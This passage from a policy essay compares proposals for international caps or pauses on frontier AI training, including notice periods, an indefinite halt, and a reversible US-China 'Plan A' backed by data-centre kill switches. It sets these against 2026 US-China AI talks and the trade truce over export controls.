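A state that wants the cap to end therefore only has to withhold its consent. The treaty is assumed to have 33 members, China and the NATO states. If each had a 98% chance of accepting the conditions, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept would be about 51%. Finke suggests that approval by a smaller group of members could be enough. That would make agreement easier, but states outside the group would have less reason to join. Renegotiating with so many governments also takes a lot of resources, and Koremenos found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that states are less inclined to choose finite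 terms when these require more resources.

The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre is 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier facility in about four. With four months' notice, a member that reacted at once could be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready.

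Such a short notice period has two weaknesses. If the member discovered the construction two months late, the outsider could have a two-month head start. The other members would also get only four months' warning that one of them was about to resume, and that member would probably have its data centres ready. Finke notes that four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Koremenos co-wrote. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty.

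A fixed cap would also become less strict during those five years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If this continued, a model trained at the cap after five years would be as capable as one trained with 243 times as much computing power at the start. The cap would probably slow research on algorithms, but Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under it.

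#### No end date

Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting both training and research on algorithms. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than developers used for some widely available models in 2025, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

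The halt could last for decades. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting it, including an alignment research field with a record of many years of success and a single AI project under global monitoring. They concede that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but don't think anyone can be confident it would be enough.

Koremenos's findings would predict the opposite for such an uncertain field. The drafters could reply that a coffee quota set too low for five years does limited damage, whereas a halt on AI that ends too early might do irreversible damage. They also provide for a review conference every three years, so members could discuss new terms while the old ones stay in force.

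The risk that the halt lasts too long is much greater, though. An executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously on any amendment, so either country could keep the halt in place after the danger had passed, for instance because it expected to lose the race that followed.

A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but during those months it would have to hand over or disable its large stocks of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. This deters early exit more strongly than any of the five precedents did. It also means a government would have to be very sure before signing. Scher and colleagues think leaders who understood the danger would accept these terms, because even a 10% chance of extinction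 is intolerable, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist today.

#### A pause that the parties can reverse

In Plan A, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes the plan as a pause of a couple of years in frontier development, so the pause covers only part of the delay. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 calls the plan basically an arms control deal that allows research on aligning and controlling AI to continue. The AI Futures Project prefers the plan to a complete and permanent pause, partly because it expects a permanent pause to collapse.

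Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in the podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that if the deal failed, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added since it began. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or they could build the centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

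Plan A addresses the problem of developers who spend a pause preparing for its end. If computing power doubled every six months during a five-year deal, each country would have about 1,000 times as much at the end as at the start. A country that broke the deal would normally keep all of it. Under Plan A, both that country and its rival would have to race with roughly the computing power they had on the first day. They would still have any better algorithms developed during the deal, because nobody can destroy what researchers have learned.

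The threat also has to be believable. A government might hesitate to destroy data centres that by then ran hospitals and banks, especially if its own would be destroyed next. It might instead use the threat to win concessions on trade or Taiwan. Semafor compares the plan's picture of world leaders setting politics aside to a fairy tale, though the AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

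### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted even a short pause. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, with some form of international coordination to follow, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

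Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China took the same position. Xi spoke instead about keeping AI under human control. After the summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the American lead was a year or more, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months. A government that believes it is that far ahead could pause for longer without falling behind, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion and said he wanted to keep the lead.

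The US and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They planned the next exchange for November, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

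A hotline doesn't commit anyone to restraint, but making it work would require some steps that a pause would also need. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They could also use that threshold as a review trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful and said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

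### A one-year truce comes due

The United States and China have more experience with time-limited commitments in trade. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. China responded in October with broader controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side suspended its new rules for a year (Jones Day, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, 2025). China separately suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026.

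Unless the governments acted, the restrictions on both sides would return when the year ended. This resembles snapback, except that each government controlled only its own restrictions. On 24 September 2026, more than six weeks before the deadline, Bessent announced that the two countries would extend the truce to 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China confirmed its part of the extension on 9 November, one day before its suspension was due to end.

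A week later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been using through data centres abroad. China said this violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But on 24 November China extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January. The next day, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20% on China.

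The truce between the United States and China lasted its full year and both sides renewed it, so these rivals can keep a time-limited promise. It helped that each could quickly hurt the other. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and American buyers would soon notice if shipments stopped, whereas a secret AI training run is much harder to detect.

In the dispute over chips, the United States kept its suspended rule on hold but tightened restrictions in another way, which the narrow promise did not prevent. An AI agreement that covered only pretraining would leave a similar gap.

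Both extensions are also short. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stresses that China has suspended its export controls for longer, not abolished them. If the two countries renewed the truce every two months, with a 90% chance of success each time, it would have a 53% chance of lasting another year. Short terms let both governments keep their leverage, but businesses can't plan around them. The law firm note *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (Mondaq, 2026) advises companies to prepare for the possible return of the American rule.

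The new dates give China a small advantage, whether or not it intended one. Its minerals suspension runs 17 days longer than the rest of the truce, so China can see whether the United States renews in January before it has to decide about gallium. In an AI pause, a government that could wait for its rival to commit first would have the same advantage, so the rival would want both commitments to end on the same day.
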